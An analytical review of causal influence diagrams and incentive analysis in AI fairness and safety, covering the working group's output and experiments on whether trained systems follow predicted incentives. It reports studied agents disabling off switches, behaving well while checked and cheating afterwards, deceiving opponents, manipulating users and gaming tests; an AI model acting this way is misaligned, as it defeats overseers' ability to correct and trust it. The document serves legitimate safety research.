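For fairness, Everitt and colleagues returned to the Berkeley admissions case and imagined two universities that both consider an applicant's choice of department. One wants the right number of students in each department. The other secretly wants to change the balance of men and women, and uses department as a proxy for gender. The causal path from gender to admission is the same at both, but only the second university might gain by learning applicants' gender. They suggested that this could make it guilty of discrimination, but acknowledged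 that an outsider may be unable to discover a university's real goals.

Their safety example was a question-answering system that earns a reward for correct answers. If people trust the system, predicting that a company will go bankrupt could scare off investors and cause the bankruptcy. The diagram has a directed path from the answer, through the state of the world, to the reward. Everitt and colleagues used it to examine a remedy proposed by Stuart Armstrong, which involves tossing a coin after each question. If the coin lands heads, people read the answer and the reward is always zero. If it lands tails, nobody reads the answer and the system is rewarded for accuracy. Heads removes the arrows into the reward, and tails removes the arrow from the answer to the world, so the system never has both a reason to influence events and a way to do it.

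The two examples use different theorems, though. The university example needs the test for value of information, and the question-answering example needs the test for value of control. The 2020 preprint similarly uses response incentives for fairness and control incentives for the recommender. In these papers, the two fields shared a kind of diagram and a style of proof more than any one test.

### One test, opposite wishes

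The response incentive is a better example of a single test that is useful in both AI safety and fairness, since developers want a system to have an incentive to respond to a shutdown instruction but not to a person's race.

Suppose an agent earns 10 units of utility for finishing a task and sees an instruction to continue or stop. If its utility depends only on the task, and the instruction carries no information about the task, the instruction is nonrequisite and the test rules out a response incentive. Some optimal policy then ignores the instruction, which is the problem safety researchers worry about. If a designer adds a bonus for stopping when told to, the graph gains an arrow from the instruction to the utility and admits a response incentive. The optimal agent stops when told if the bonus is 12, but always continues if the bonus is 4, even though the graph is the same in both cases.

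The theorem is therefore more useful against discrimination than for making a shutdown instruction work. A negative result guarantees that the system has no incentive to respond to race, whereas a positive result shows only that a response to the instruction is possible. That response might also be the wrong one, such as disabling the channel that carries the instruction.

Other safety problems don't have this disadvantage. The remedy for the click-maximising recommender and the proof in *MONA* both rely on negative results, which give as strong a guarantee there as in fairness.

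### Counting the group's papers

The Causal Incentives Working Group lists 20 papers on its website, the latest from 2024, and marks two as superseded. The table sorts the other 18 by their titles and the group's short descriptions. A paper counts as fairness if either mentions unfairness, and as safety if either mentions AI safety, a way an AI system could do harm, or a way for people to control or correct an AI system. Everything else counts as general theory or software, even if the paper contains a safety example.

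| Year | Safety | Fairness | General theory and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2022 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 1 | 10 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. *Counterfactual Harm* and a paper on how learning agents react when users override their actions could both move from safety to general theory, which would make the split 5 to 12. Two papers, one on how to recognise an agent and one on how to define its intentions, could move the other way, which would make it 9 to 8. Fairness has one paper in each case.

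The group did not abandon safety for fairness. If its work drifted at all, it moved towards general theory, including games with several agents, rival theories of rational decision and conditions under which an agent must learn a causal model. The group published two safety papers a year from 2021 to 2023, while the number of theory papers went up and down. It published no safety papers in 2024, but with so few papers overall, that is weak evidence of a change.

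The count probably understates the theory's contribution to safety. *Agent Incentives* is in the last column, although it supplied the test that *MONA* later used. Publication dates also lag behind the work. One of the two 2021 safety papers, on reward tampering, had been available as a preprint since 2019.

There isn't much sign that safety work was harder to publish, either. The AAAI conference accepted three of the group's papers for 2022, all co-written by Carey and Everitt: one on path-specific objectives, one on unfair predictions from fair labels, and a purely theoretical one on value of information. But the two papers listed as winning awards are both general theory.

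The group's list leaves out the paper by Mishra and colleagues, which would be its only entry for mechanism design and is the best single piece of evidence for drift. Mishra and colleagues present mechanism design as relevant to safe AI, but their examples are a labour market and textbook games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. None involves an AI system that might deceive its designers or resist correction.

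### What Carey conceded

In a 2021 *AMA* on the AI Alignment Forum, a reader asked the alignment researcher Paul Christiano what he thought of the causal incentives work. Christiano gave several reasons to doubt that it would go far. Carey replied in the comments, largely accepting the facts but taking a more hopeful view. He conceded that the group "haven't engaged much on safety issues in the last year", partly because its projects had to fit within people's doctorates. He expected the same constraint the following year, but thought the group could study safety more now that some of the framework was finished.

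Carey himself started a doctorate in statistics at Oxford in 2020, according to his CV, while leading FHI's work on AI safety. A doctoral student needs results that examiners can check, and a proof about graphs is easier to check than progress on alignment. That may be why the constraint mattered, though Carey didn't say so.

In the same reply he described a modest goal. For particular variables, such as a shutdown button or a person's values, he wanted to prove either how to remove an agent's incentive to control them or why this was impossible under realistic assumptions. The group did return to these problems, in a 2022 paper on path-specific objectives and a 2023 paper by Carey and Everitt on human control. Carey's thesis has a part on safe shutdown, but another part goes back to pure theory, on which observations are "material", meaning that an agent would lose expected utility if it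 could no longer see them.

The 2019 paper, labeled Part I, promised a second part that would extend its tests to several decisions and several agents, but no such paper is on the group's list. The 2022 theoretical paper gives a complete test for value of information in one class of diagrams with several decisions, and causal games can represent several agents. The list includes nothing comparable for response or control incentives, the concepts that safety researchers most need for systems that act many times.

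The work on games was partly an attempt to fill this gap. One of Christiano's objections was that two systems could jointly have an incentive to manipulate the world, which the existing tests would miss. Everitt replied that incentives in multi-agent diagrams were meant for such cases, and that he was fairly confident the group would work them out. By his account, some of the papers in the theory column were preparation for safety work. But when Hammond and colleagues published the full theory of causal games, their examples were a job market and home insurance.

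The group continued to describe its purpose as safety. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues said they were motivated by the worry that agents might avoid correction, manipulate users or interfere with their own learning. A later series of posts, beginning with *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, also has safety in its title (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). A statement of purpose is easy to make, so this is weaker evidence than the papers themselves.

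### Adoption by other researchers

The clearest outside use of one of the group's theorems is in fairness, where Jørgensen and colleagues based their definition of a fair goal on the test for value of information. Researchers elsewhere have mostly used the diagrams without the incentive tests.

*Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, the 2025 paper on deterrence, is a good example. Maarten Vonk, Mauricio Gonzalez Soto and Anna Kononova wrote it, and none of them is among the 13 members named in the group's 2023 tutorial. In their causal game, a country is equally likely to be strong or weak and can send a potential attacker an explicit or a vague warning. In the equilibrium they examine, only a strong country sends an explicit warning, and the attacker strikes only if the country is weak, whatever the message. The country gets 1 if there is no attack and −1 if it is attacked while weak.

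An observer of this equilibrium would find that countries sending explicit warnings get 1 on average. But if allies made the country send an explicit warning whether it was strong or weak, it would get 1 when strong and −1 when weak, for an average of 0. The averages differ because the country's strength prevents attacks, and the warning only accompanies that strength. A causal game separates these two calculations, which is useful to a defence ministry. However, the paper leaves out counterfactuals because researchers dispute the practical value of counterfactuals, and both the response incentive and the instrumental control incentive depend on them. It also leaves out cases in which the players can adapt to a change in the game, which are the cases mechanised graphs are meant to handle. Vonk and his co-authors say that practical applications of causal game theory "remain limited", and that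 many researchers avoid causal and game-theoretic models because they are hard to understand and use.

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) extends the group's models towards economics, which it describes as slow to adopt Pearl's graphs. It cites the structural versions of influence diagrams and causal games as refinements of Koller and Milch's work. This supports the view that the modelling language is general, but gives no evidence about whether the incentive tests are.

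Safety researchers have also found a new use for the diagrams. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), an agent built on a language model draws a causal influence diagram of its own task before acting. It identifies the outside factors, its available actions and its objectives, then alternates between acting with the diagram as a guide and revising the diagram in light of what happens. People can inspect the diagram too. Because the agent does the analysis itself, the benefit depends on whether drawing the diagram makes it notice risks, and a theorem about optimal policies can't establish that.

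Others still use the diagrams simply to state an alignment problem precisely, as in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

### What reuse is evidence for

The theorems in *Agent Incentives* hold for every diagram with a single decision, so they apply to hiring or insurance pricing whenever those can be drawn as such a diagram. Further applications therefore show that the formalism is flexible, but not that the analyst has drawn the right arrows or that a trained system behaves like the optimal agent. The tools' value for safety depends on both.

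Working in a second field can still improve the definitions, because it supplies more cases in which they might fail. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues proposed clearing a classifier of discrimination if information about a person's race would not improve its performance. That test would clear the grade predictor, despite its response incentive on race. Carey and colleagues had described the same pattern in a model that predicts car accidents from people's addresses, and suggested that a combined test could require both incentives before calling a problem unfair. Such cases showed that an incentive to learn about something differs from an incentive to respond to it, which also matters for safety.

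Drift is also hard to infer from a paper's subject. A paper about a job market could be a distraction from alignment, or it could be the simplest setting in which to get the mathematics right before moving on to harder ones. Whether anyone does move on would distinguish the two. In his 2021 reply, Carey proposed much the same standard, which was to apply causal analysis and its alternatives to a range of safety problems to find out whether it captures what matters.

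### Why fairness is an easier case

Success in fairness is weaker evidence for safety because the conditions differ. A grade predictor makes one prediction about each applicant, which suits tests designed for a single decision. Its developers usually know which attributes to check, because discrimination law names them, and they can compare the predictions with the grades students later get. A recommender has none of these advantages, because it acts thousands of times and the users' beliefs it affects are hard to define and observe.

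A classifier also has few ways to act that its diagram leaves out. It outputs a score, and the developer knows what it sees and what objective its training rewards, an advantage Everitt and colleagues pointed out in 2019. A more capable agent may find routes to its goal that are missing from the diagram. The same paper mentions a demonstration that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code. An agent could in principle use this to change its score without finishing the game. An analyst who knew only the rules of the game would draw no arrow from the player's moves to the code that keeps the score, and so would wrongly conclude that the agent couldn't tamper with it.

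With advanced systems, it may not be clear where to put the decision node. *Discovering Agents*, a 2023 paper from the group, defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Carey commented that this definition works well once someone has divided a system's variables into ordinary ones and the mechanisms behind them, but that a physical system doesn't come with that division. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a represented wish to save its queen. He thought the paper showed how hard it is to identify an agent more than how to do it in practice.

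## Why might a trained system not follow the incentives in its diagram?

Even an analyst who puts the decision node in the right place has described only an optimal agent. To predict from a graph what a trained system will do, a developer has to make four assumptions:

- the real probabilities and payoffs produce the incentive that the graph admits;
- training finds an optimal policy, or something close to one;
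- the trained system goes on pursuing its training objective in new situations;
- the graph includes every causal path that matters.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. It could raise its score by driving away users who are hard to predict. This would bring no benefit if all users were equally predictable, although the diagram would be the same. If some are harder to predict, a weak system may never learn how to make them leave. Another system might learn to promote celebrity news because users reliably clicked on it during training, and keep promoting it after they lose interest. An analyst who assumed a fixed set of users would leave out the arrow from recommendations to which users return, and so would find no incentive to drive users away.

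Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is "revealed" if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the system actually does it. They point out that Everitt and colleagues' 2019 work identifies only which incentives are present. A classifier, for example, would score better if it memorised the answers to its final test, but developers hide this incentive by withholding the test data.

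### Which policies a negative result covers

A finding of no response incentive is weaker than a finding of no instrumental control incentive. When the reduced graph has no directed path from a variable to the decision, *Agent Incentives* proves that some optimal policy ignores the variable, but training may find a different policy.

For instance, the grade predictor has no response incentive on gender. Suppose grades run from 0 to 100 and the best possible model, which uses only the applicant's school, has a mean squared error of 100. A second model makes the same predictions but adds one point for every man and subtracts one for every woman. Its mean squared error is 100 + 1² = 101, which is only 1 per cent above the optimum, yet its predictions for a man and a woman from the same school differ by two points. A developer who looked only at accuracy could easily accept this model.

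Withholding gender from the model gives a stronger guarantee, because the full graph then has no directed path from gender to the prediction, so even a badly trained model cannot respond to gender. Kusner and colleagues' older condition for counterfactual fairness works this way.

The proof for instrumental control also covers every policy. If no directed path runs from the decision through a variable to a utility, even a random or half-trained policy gains no utility through that variable. A recommender rewarded only for clicks predicted from users' original opinions therefore gets no reward at any stage of training for changing those opinions.

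| Negative result for a variable X | Policies it covers | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| No directed path from X to the decision in the reduced graph | At least one optimal policy | Training finds a policy that responds to X |
| No directed path from X to the decision in the full graph | Every policy | Decisions correlate with X through a common cause |
| No directed path from the decision through X to a utility | Every policy | The system influences X as a side effect |

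The side effect may even be unavoidable, since *Agent Incentives* notes that all optimal policies might change a variable in the same way although that variable has no effect on utility. The guarantee also covers only the utility in the diagram. If a recommender came to pursue angry comments instead of predicted clicks, changing people's opinions could help it get them.

### When the learning algorithm matters

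Krueger and colleagues tested whether different learning algorithms would follow the same available incentive. In one test, an agent repeatedly plays a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that defects gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers wanted a short-sighted agent, so they had it learn only from the current round's reward. Such an agent should defect, and with an ordinary learning algorithm it almost always did.

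They then added population-based training, in which copies of the best fifth of the learners periodically replace the worst fifth. Many of these learners cooperated, especially when the population was large and replacement was frequent. Each learner's update rule still ignored future rewards, but learners that cooperated with themselves scored higher and so were more likely to survive.

Even without this selection, Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, failed the test in three of five runs, cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because the agent usually repeated its last move, its experience was mostly of cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5. This made cooperation look better than it was for a short-sighted agent.

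In the other test, a system had to predict two random quantities, each with an average of zero, so the most accurate prediction for both was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became exactly zero in the next round and therefore easy to predict. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but can remove all the variance of the other quantity later. Again, ordinary training passed the test, while population-based training with many learners often failed it.

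In a simulated recommender that Farquhar and colleagues later reused, population-based training improved prediction accuracy sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. It caused more change than ordinary training only when recommenders exceeded 60 per cent accuracy, and below that level it caused less. Good behaviour in a weak system may therefore be poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave, even if developers train both the same way.

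Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. It reduced failures in both simple tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, but it did not work well in the recommender.

An analyst who drew the diagram from the learner's update rule would include only the current reward as utility. The test would then show no incentive to influence the next round. That is correct for the update rule but not for the process that determines which learners survive. The same problem could affect the short-sighted training in *MONA*. If a developer trained many models this way and kept those with the best long-run results, the selection could restore the incentive that the method removes.

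### Capable pursuit of the wrong goal

In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, systems improved their scores by means the designers didn't want. A system can also learn a goal that stops earning reward when circumstances change. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This can happen even if the reward is exactly what the designers intended.

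Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, so an optimal policy could follow either, and a correct diagram of the training environment could not have shown which one the agent would learn.

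In another experiment, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, which separated colour from shape. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. In a different maze, agents earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. They trained with twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was usually the hard part. When later given twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect keys they could not use.

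The CoinRun agent was an actor-critic system, so the researchers could compare the actor's behaviour with the critic's scores. The critic gave high scores to being next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, even though the critic's scores fell afterwards. An analyst using a diagram with the critic's score as the actor's utility would have predicted that the actor would stop at the wall. The actor had learned a proxy for the critic's scores, which were themselves based on a proxy for the coin.

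Placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines how rare such levels can be before training stops working. Suppose total reward on each level is between 0 and 1, and a share α of training levels distinguish the true goal from a proxy. A policy that always pursues the proxy is optimal on all the other levels, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, it can accept this one whenever α is no larger than ε. The same policy could do very badly after deployment if most levels there distinguish the two goals.

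An agent can be close to optimal in training and still have learned the wrong goal. Experiments with standard reinforcement learning in three grid-based maze games confirmed this. In two of the games, agents pursued a proxy for the true goal until about 10 per cent of the training levels distinguished the two. In the third, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this.

The proposed solution is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If a mouse ignores cheese that isn't in the usual corner, it then trains on more levels of that kind. In theory, an agent within ε of the smallest possible worst-case shortfall is also within ε of the best average score on any mixture of the available levels. In practice, the method usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels than ordinary training, but one version did worse in the game with keys and chests because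 it estimated the best possible scores badly.

This remedy works only if the developer can train the agent in situations where the goals lead to different behavior, and can reward it correctly there. A causal diagram might help by showing which variables training should vary independently, such as the position of the cheese, but it would not reveal a proxy the analyst hadn't thought to include.

### Does training produce systems that want reward?

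The alignment researcher Alex Turner has argued since 2022 that trained systems generally do not aim for reward. In his account, reward is a signal that the learning algorithm uses to strengthen the computations that led to the rewarded action.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it won't necessarily want to press the button, because training never strengthened an interest in it. Turner also doubts that theorems about learning optimal policies apply to realistic systems. Such theorems typically require an agent to explore all its options, and a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

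This is a serious objection to some uses of incentive analysis. A diagram might show that an agent could get the most reward by rewriting the code that computes it. According to Turner, an agent that never tried this in training need not have learned to pursue it. The objection is weaker for the click-maximising recommender, which can try inflammatory posts thousands of times. Training would strengthen the computations that choose those posts, so the recommender could learn to manipulate users without having clicks as a goal. Turner's account is also consistent with the negative results about control. If changed opinions never add to the reward, they cannot lead training to strengthen manipulation.

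Some critics reply that training will favour reward-seeking as systems come to understand their situation, because a system that chooses actions to earn reward should outperform one that just tries to complete the task whenever those goals differ. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disputed Turner's conclusion for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest case is a system that plans by predicting the reward of different actions and choosing the action with the highest predicted reward.

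*Two notions of a goal* responds to Turner by distinguishing the states an agent tries to reach from the measure of success that shapes its learning. After training, an agent only chooses actions, whereas people keep learning as they act. In these terms, the utility node in a diagram of training is a measure of success, and the diagram doesn't show that the trained system has that measure as its goal.

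Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. Language models learn about reward from their training text, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about it. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a system that primarily seeks reward unless developers push it in that direction. He distinguishes such a system from the many recent models that cheat on tasks, for example by writing code that returns the expected answers to specific tests. A model might do this to appear to have solved the task, without valuing the reward signal.

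This difference in motive may not matter much to a developer worried about a model cheating on tests. The graph admits the incentive regardless of motive, because it has a directed path from the code through the test results to the reward. Motive matters more for predicting whether the model would tamper with the system that records its reward.

### Which system is the agent?

The diagram could describe a finished model, the process that trained it, or both. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to decide, which is to count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

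"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse goes right, its chance of finding the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it goes left. If the floor changed so that the mouse slipped 75 per cent of the time, going left would be better. A mouse that learned about the change and switched direction would count as an agent.

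Further experiments can reveal what the agent values. If the mouse's position no longer affected its chance of getting cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice. It therefore values its position only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into a procedure for identifying decision and utility nodes, and prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under several assumptions.

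If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, so the thermostat alone is not an agent under this definition. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, for most reinforcement learning systems, the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally isn't, because its rule for choosing actions no longer changes. In CoinRun, the finished network kept running right after the coin was moved, but retraining with randomly placed coins produced different behaviour. An incentive diagram of training therefore predicts what retraining would tend to produce. The finished system may still act as if its actions had the same consequences as in training.

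Kenton and colleagues also re-examined the recommender that is rewarded for predicted clicks, which *Agent Incentives* had proposed as safe. As Carey and colleagues had warned, the incentive to influence users can return if developers train the click model on users whom earlier posts had influenced. The ordinary graph looks the same with or without this flaw, but the mechanised graph shows it as a path to the recommender's decision rule from the way users react to posts.

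They wrote that this example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis". The admission is notable because Everitt co-wrote both papers. They propose trusting the analysis only when the mechanisms of all non-decision variables are independent of other mechanisms. Checking this requires the mechanised graph or knowledge of how the developers built each component.

Leaving out some detail can also help. In 2019 Christiano questioned incentive analysis because the single-decision test can miss the incentives of an actor-critic system. Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies both the actor and the critic as agents, so the test doesn't apply. If the analyst leaves out the critic and draws the system as one agent choosing actions, the test finds the expected incentives.

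The procedure still requires judgement. It assumes that agents respond optimally to each change and that experimenters can make the necessary changes in a way the agents can learn about. The results also depend on which variables the analyst includes. If the agent's real goal is missing, the procedure may label one of that goal's causes as the goal.

### Language models trained in stages

Developers usually train a language-model agent in several stages, so there is no single obvious place for the decision and utility nodes. A simplified sequence might look like this:

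| Stage | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from existing text | A prediction of the next piece of text | Accuracy |
| Learning from human preferences | A complete answer | A score that represents people's judgements |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks | A series of actions | Whether the result passes the checks |
| Use after training | The next action | Unclear |

Each training stage has different incentives. In the first, the model predicts text that already exists, so its predictions cannot change the text and it has no incentive to influence the world through them. If people judge the answers in the second stage, a path runs from the answer through their beliefs to the score, which admits an incentive to mislead them. The third stage admits incentives to influence anything that affects the checks. Finding no incentive in one stage doesn't rule one out in the next, and the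 final model combines what it learned in all of them.

An analyst drawing a diagram of a trained model could use as its utility the user's instructions, the reward from the final stage of training, or a learned goal that matches neither. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a possible example of such a goal in InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The model competently answered questions its developers had not intended it to answer, including questions about how to commit crimes. The conjecture is that goal misgeneralisation caused this, rather than a badly specified reward.

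Kenton and colleagues' definition suggests an experiment, because a language model can adapt to new information without retraining. Suppose an agent books the cheapest transport for an employee. A tester could tell it that trains have become cheaper than flights and see whether it switches. The tester could then say that another organisation will pay the fare, whatever it costs. If the agent stops favouring cheap tickets, it was probably choosing them to save the employer money. If it keeps choosing them, it may be treating a low fare as a goal in itself, or it may have learned a habit.

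Such a test would examine the finished model instead of the training process. But the model's results might change with the wording or the task. The analyst might then need different utility nodes for different situations, and one diagram would not be enough to predict what the model does.

### Why fairness predictions are easier to check

A grade predictor is closer to the theory, partly because it makes a single decision. The labels in its training data also already exist, so the model can't improve its score by changing them. The developer can compare several models on data held back from training, which can expose a poor model but doesn't prove that any of them is optimal.

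The developer can also measure many forms of unfairness, such as introduced total variation, without an incentive diagram. If gender is an input with no effect on the other inputs, they can change it in each applicant's file and run the model again. This would reveal the two-point difference in the earlier example, even though the graph ruled out a response incentive. Race is harder to test this way when it affects which school an applicant attended, because changing the recorded race would leave the school unchanged.

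A recommender's influence on opinions may take months to appear, and nobody can observe what the same users would have believed if they had seen different posts. Testing one recommendation at a time could also miss a strategy that works only over a long sequence of them.

Predictors can still fail when conditions change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare goal misgeneralisation to shortcut learning, in which a supervised model relies on features that predict the right answer in training but not elsewhere. A grade predictor trained on one group of applicants might therefore be inaccurate or unfair for the next group.

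Predictions can also affect outcomes when people act on them. Krueger and colleagues cite a medical model that predicted lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. The patients with asthma had done better because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the prediction to give them less care would put them in danger, even though training had given the model no incentive to cause that harm.

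## How far have the predictions been tested?

Most experiments connected with causal incentive analysis don't test its predictions. Some calculate optimal policies without training anything, and others apply the theory's definitions to an already trained model. Only a few compare training methods for which the theory's diagrams lead to different predictions. Their results mostly support the theory, but they used small or purpose-built environments.

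### Random models

Ashurst and colleagues ran a simulation to measure how often a graph that admits an incentive for introduced total variation produces one. They used PyCID, the working group's software library, to generate random graphs with six variables, and assigned random probabilities to each variable. They collected 1,000 models that met their general criterion and another 1,000 that met the narrower criterion for P-admissible losses. In 20 per cent of the first set, the optimal predictor under zero-one loss widened the gap between groups by more than 0.01. The optimal predictor under a P-admissible loss did so in 16 per cent of the second set. Changing the number of variables or the density of the arrows made little difference.

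Ashurst and colleagues say that an incentive therefore arises "a large proportion of the time". That is fair compared with a completeness proof, which needs only one artificial model per graph. But a developer who treated every flagged graph as a warning would have been wrong about four times in five, at least for gaps of this size. A predictor that uses a feature related to the sensitive attribute may narrow the gap in the labels or leave it almost unchanged.

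The simulation measured how informative a positive result from the graph is, assuming the predictor is optimal. It involved no trained system, and the 20 per cent figure is not an estimate for real employers or schools, whose data don't have random probabilities.

Evidence from trained systems comes mainly from image recognition. Ashurst and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Wang and others on how a classifier's predictions can depend on gender even when the labels don't, because some image features correlate with both gender and the labels. They regard this as a case of introduced total variation. The study, like Wang and Russakovsky's work on cut-offs, predates the graphical criteria, so it could not have tested them.

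The theory would be fairly easy to test directly on real data. It predicts that under squared error, an optimal model that receives the sensitive attribute as an input will add nothing to the gap in the labels. A researcher could train the same model with and without the attribute on any dataset that records it, then compare how much each version adds to the gap on new cases. The prediction could fail if the model is weak or the dataset is small, which would also be useful to know.

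### Four algorithms under supervision

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) is the clearest test on learning agents. It examines what an agent learns when its actions are sometimes overridden, as when a supervisor stops a robot. The agent might ignore the overrides, or it might learn to avoid them, either by steering towards situations where they don't happen or by adopting a policy that doesn't trigger them.

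Langlois and Everitt worked out which problem each of four learning algorithms solves in the long run, and drew a diagram of that problem with the override rule as one of its variables:

- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward. The diagram admits both kinds of avoidance.
- Q-learning values each action as though the agent could freely take its best action at the next step. It therefore solves a version of the problem without overrides, and the diagram admits neither kind of avoidance.
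- Virtual Sarsa values each action using the next action the agent's policy would choose. Its diagram is the same as for Q-learning.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that actually happens, including any override. Its diagram admits steering towards other situations but not adopting a policy that avoids triggering the override.

In the main experiment, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and the environment reverses its choice 10 per cent of the time. The agent can complete either task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the real task, a supervisor checks whether the agent's policy would exploit the flaw in simulation. If so, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

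| Algorithm | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

All 100 training runs of each algorithm produced the behaviour in the table, as predicted from the diagrams. An agent that chose the real task and always completed it properly would have an expected reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies earned more by behaving well during the check and cheating afterwards. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the best choices here, despite their low reward, because their failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

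The same pattern appeared in two small grid worlds. In one, an agent could disable its off switch on the way to a goal. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves became random. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Agents trained with the other two algorithms disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. An algorithm that ignores overrides will also fail to account for damage to the agent's control of its actions.

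Unlike most of the others, this study has the advantage of a rival prediction to compare against. Earlier researchers had seen Q-learning and Sarsa behave differently in such environments. They suggested that this was because Sarsa learns about the policy it is currently following, while Q-learning learns about a different one. Virtual Sarsa learns about its current policy but behaved like Q-learning, which matched the prediction from the diagrams rather than the one from the earlier explanation.

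However, the diagrams were based on mathematical results about what each algorithm would learn, so the predictions depended mostly on those results. The proofs that the algorithms settle on these policies assume that the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often, which is realistic only in tiny environments. In an additional experiment, a fifth algorithm, REINFORCE, behaved differently from the other four, and Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work. REINFORCE is the simplest of the policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models.

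### Removing one arrow

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated path-specific objectives by comparing agents trained with and without credit for effects along a chosen causal path. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) made the same comparison for deception in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, by removing one arrow from the causal diagram during training.

In the first game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees this choice but not the signaller's strength decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The opponent attacks when the signaller retreats but not when it defends. A signaller that always defends, and so deceives the opponent when it is weak, gets 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 on average. One that defends when strong and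 retreats when weak gets 2.8.

Without any safeguard, the signaller learned to deceive. The researchers then trained it without the arrow leading from its decision to the opponent's. It could no longer gain by misleading the opponent, so it learned to retreat when weak.

In the second game, the signaller knows which of three numbers is correct and sends a message to another player, who then bets on a number. The signaller's reward depends entirely on the bet. Removing the causal arrow from the message to the bet left the signaller with nothing to gain, so it learned nothing, and the other player lost a useful source of information. An alternative method rejected any policy that met a formal definition of deception and produced honest and useful signallers in both games.

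Both results with the arrow removed match the diagrams' predictions, including the failure in the second game. But the games last one step, the other player's policy never changes, and Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that the best policies are easy to work out without training. The experiment shows that a simple learner can find the best of a few policies, which most people would have expected.

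### Definitions applied to language models

Some of the best-known work on language models uses the theory's vocabulary but does not test a graph's predictions. In 2023, Ward and other researchers published a definition of deception, along with graphical criteria and experiments that illustrate them. Sahbane and colleagues used that definition. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defined intention.

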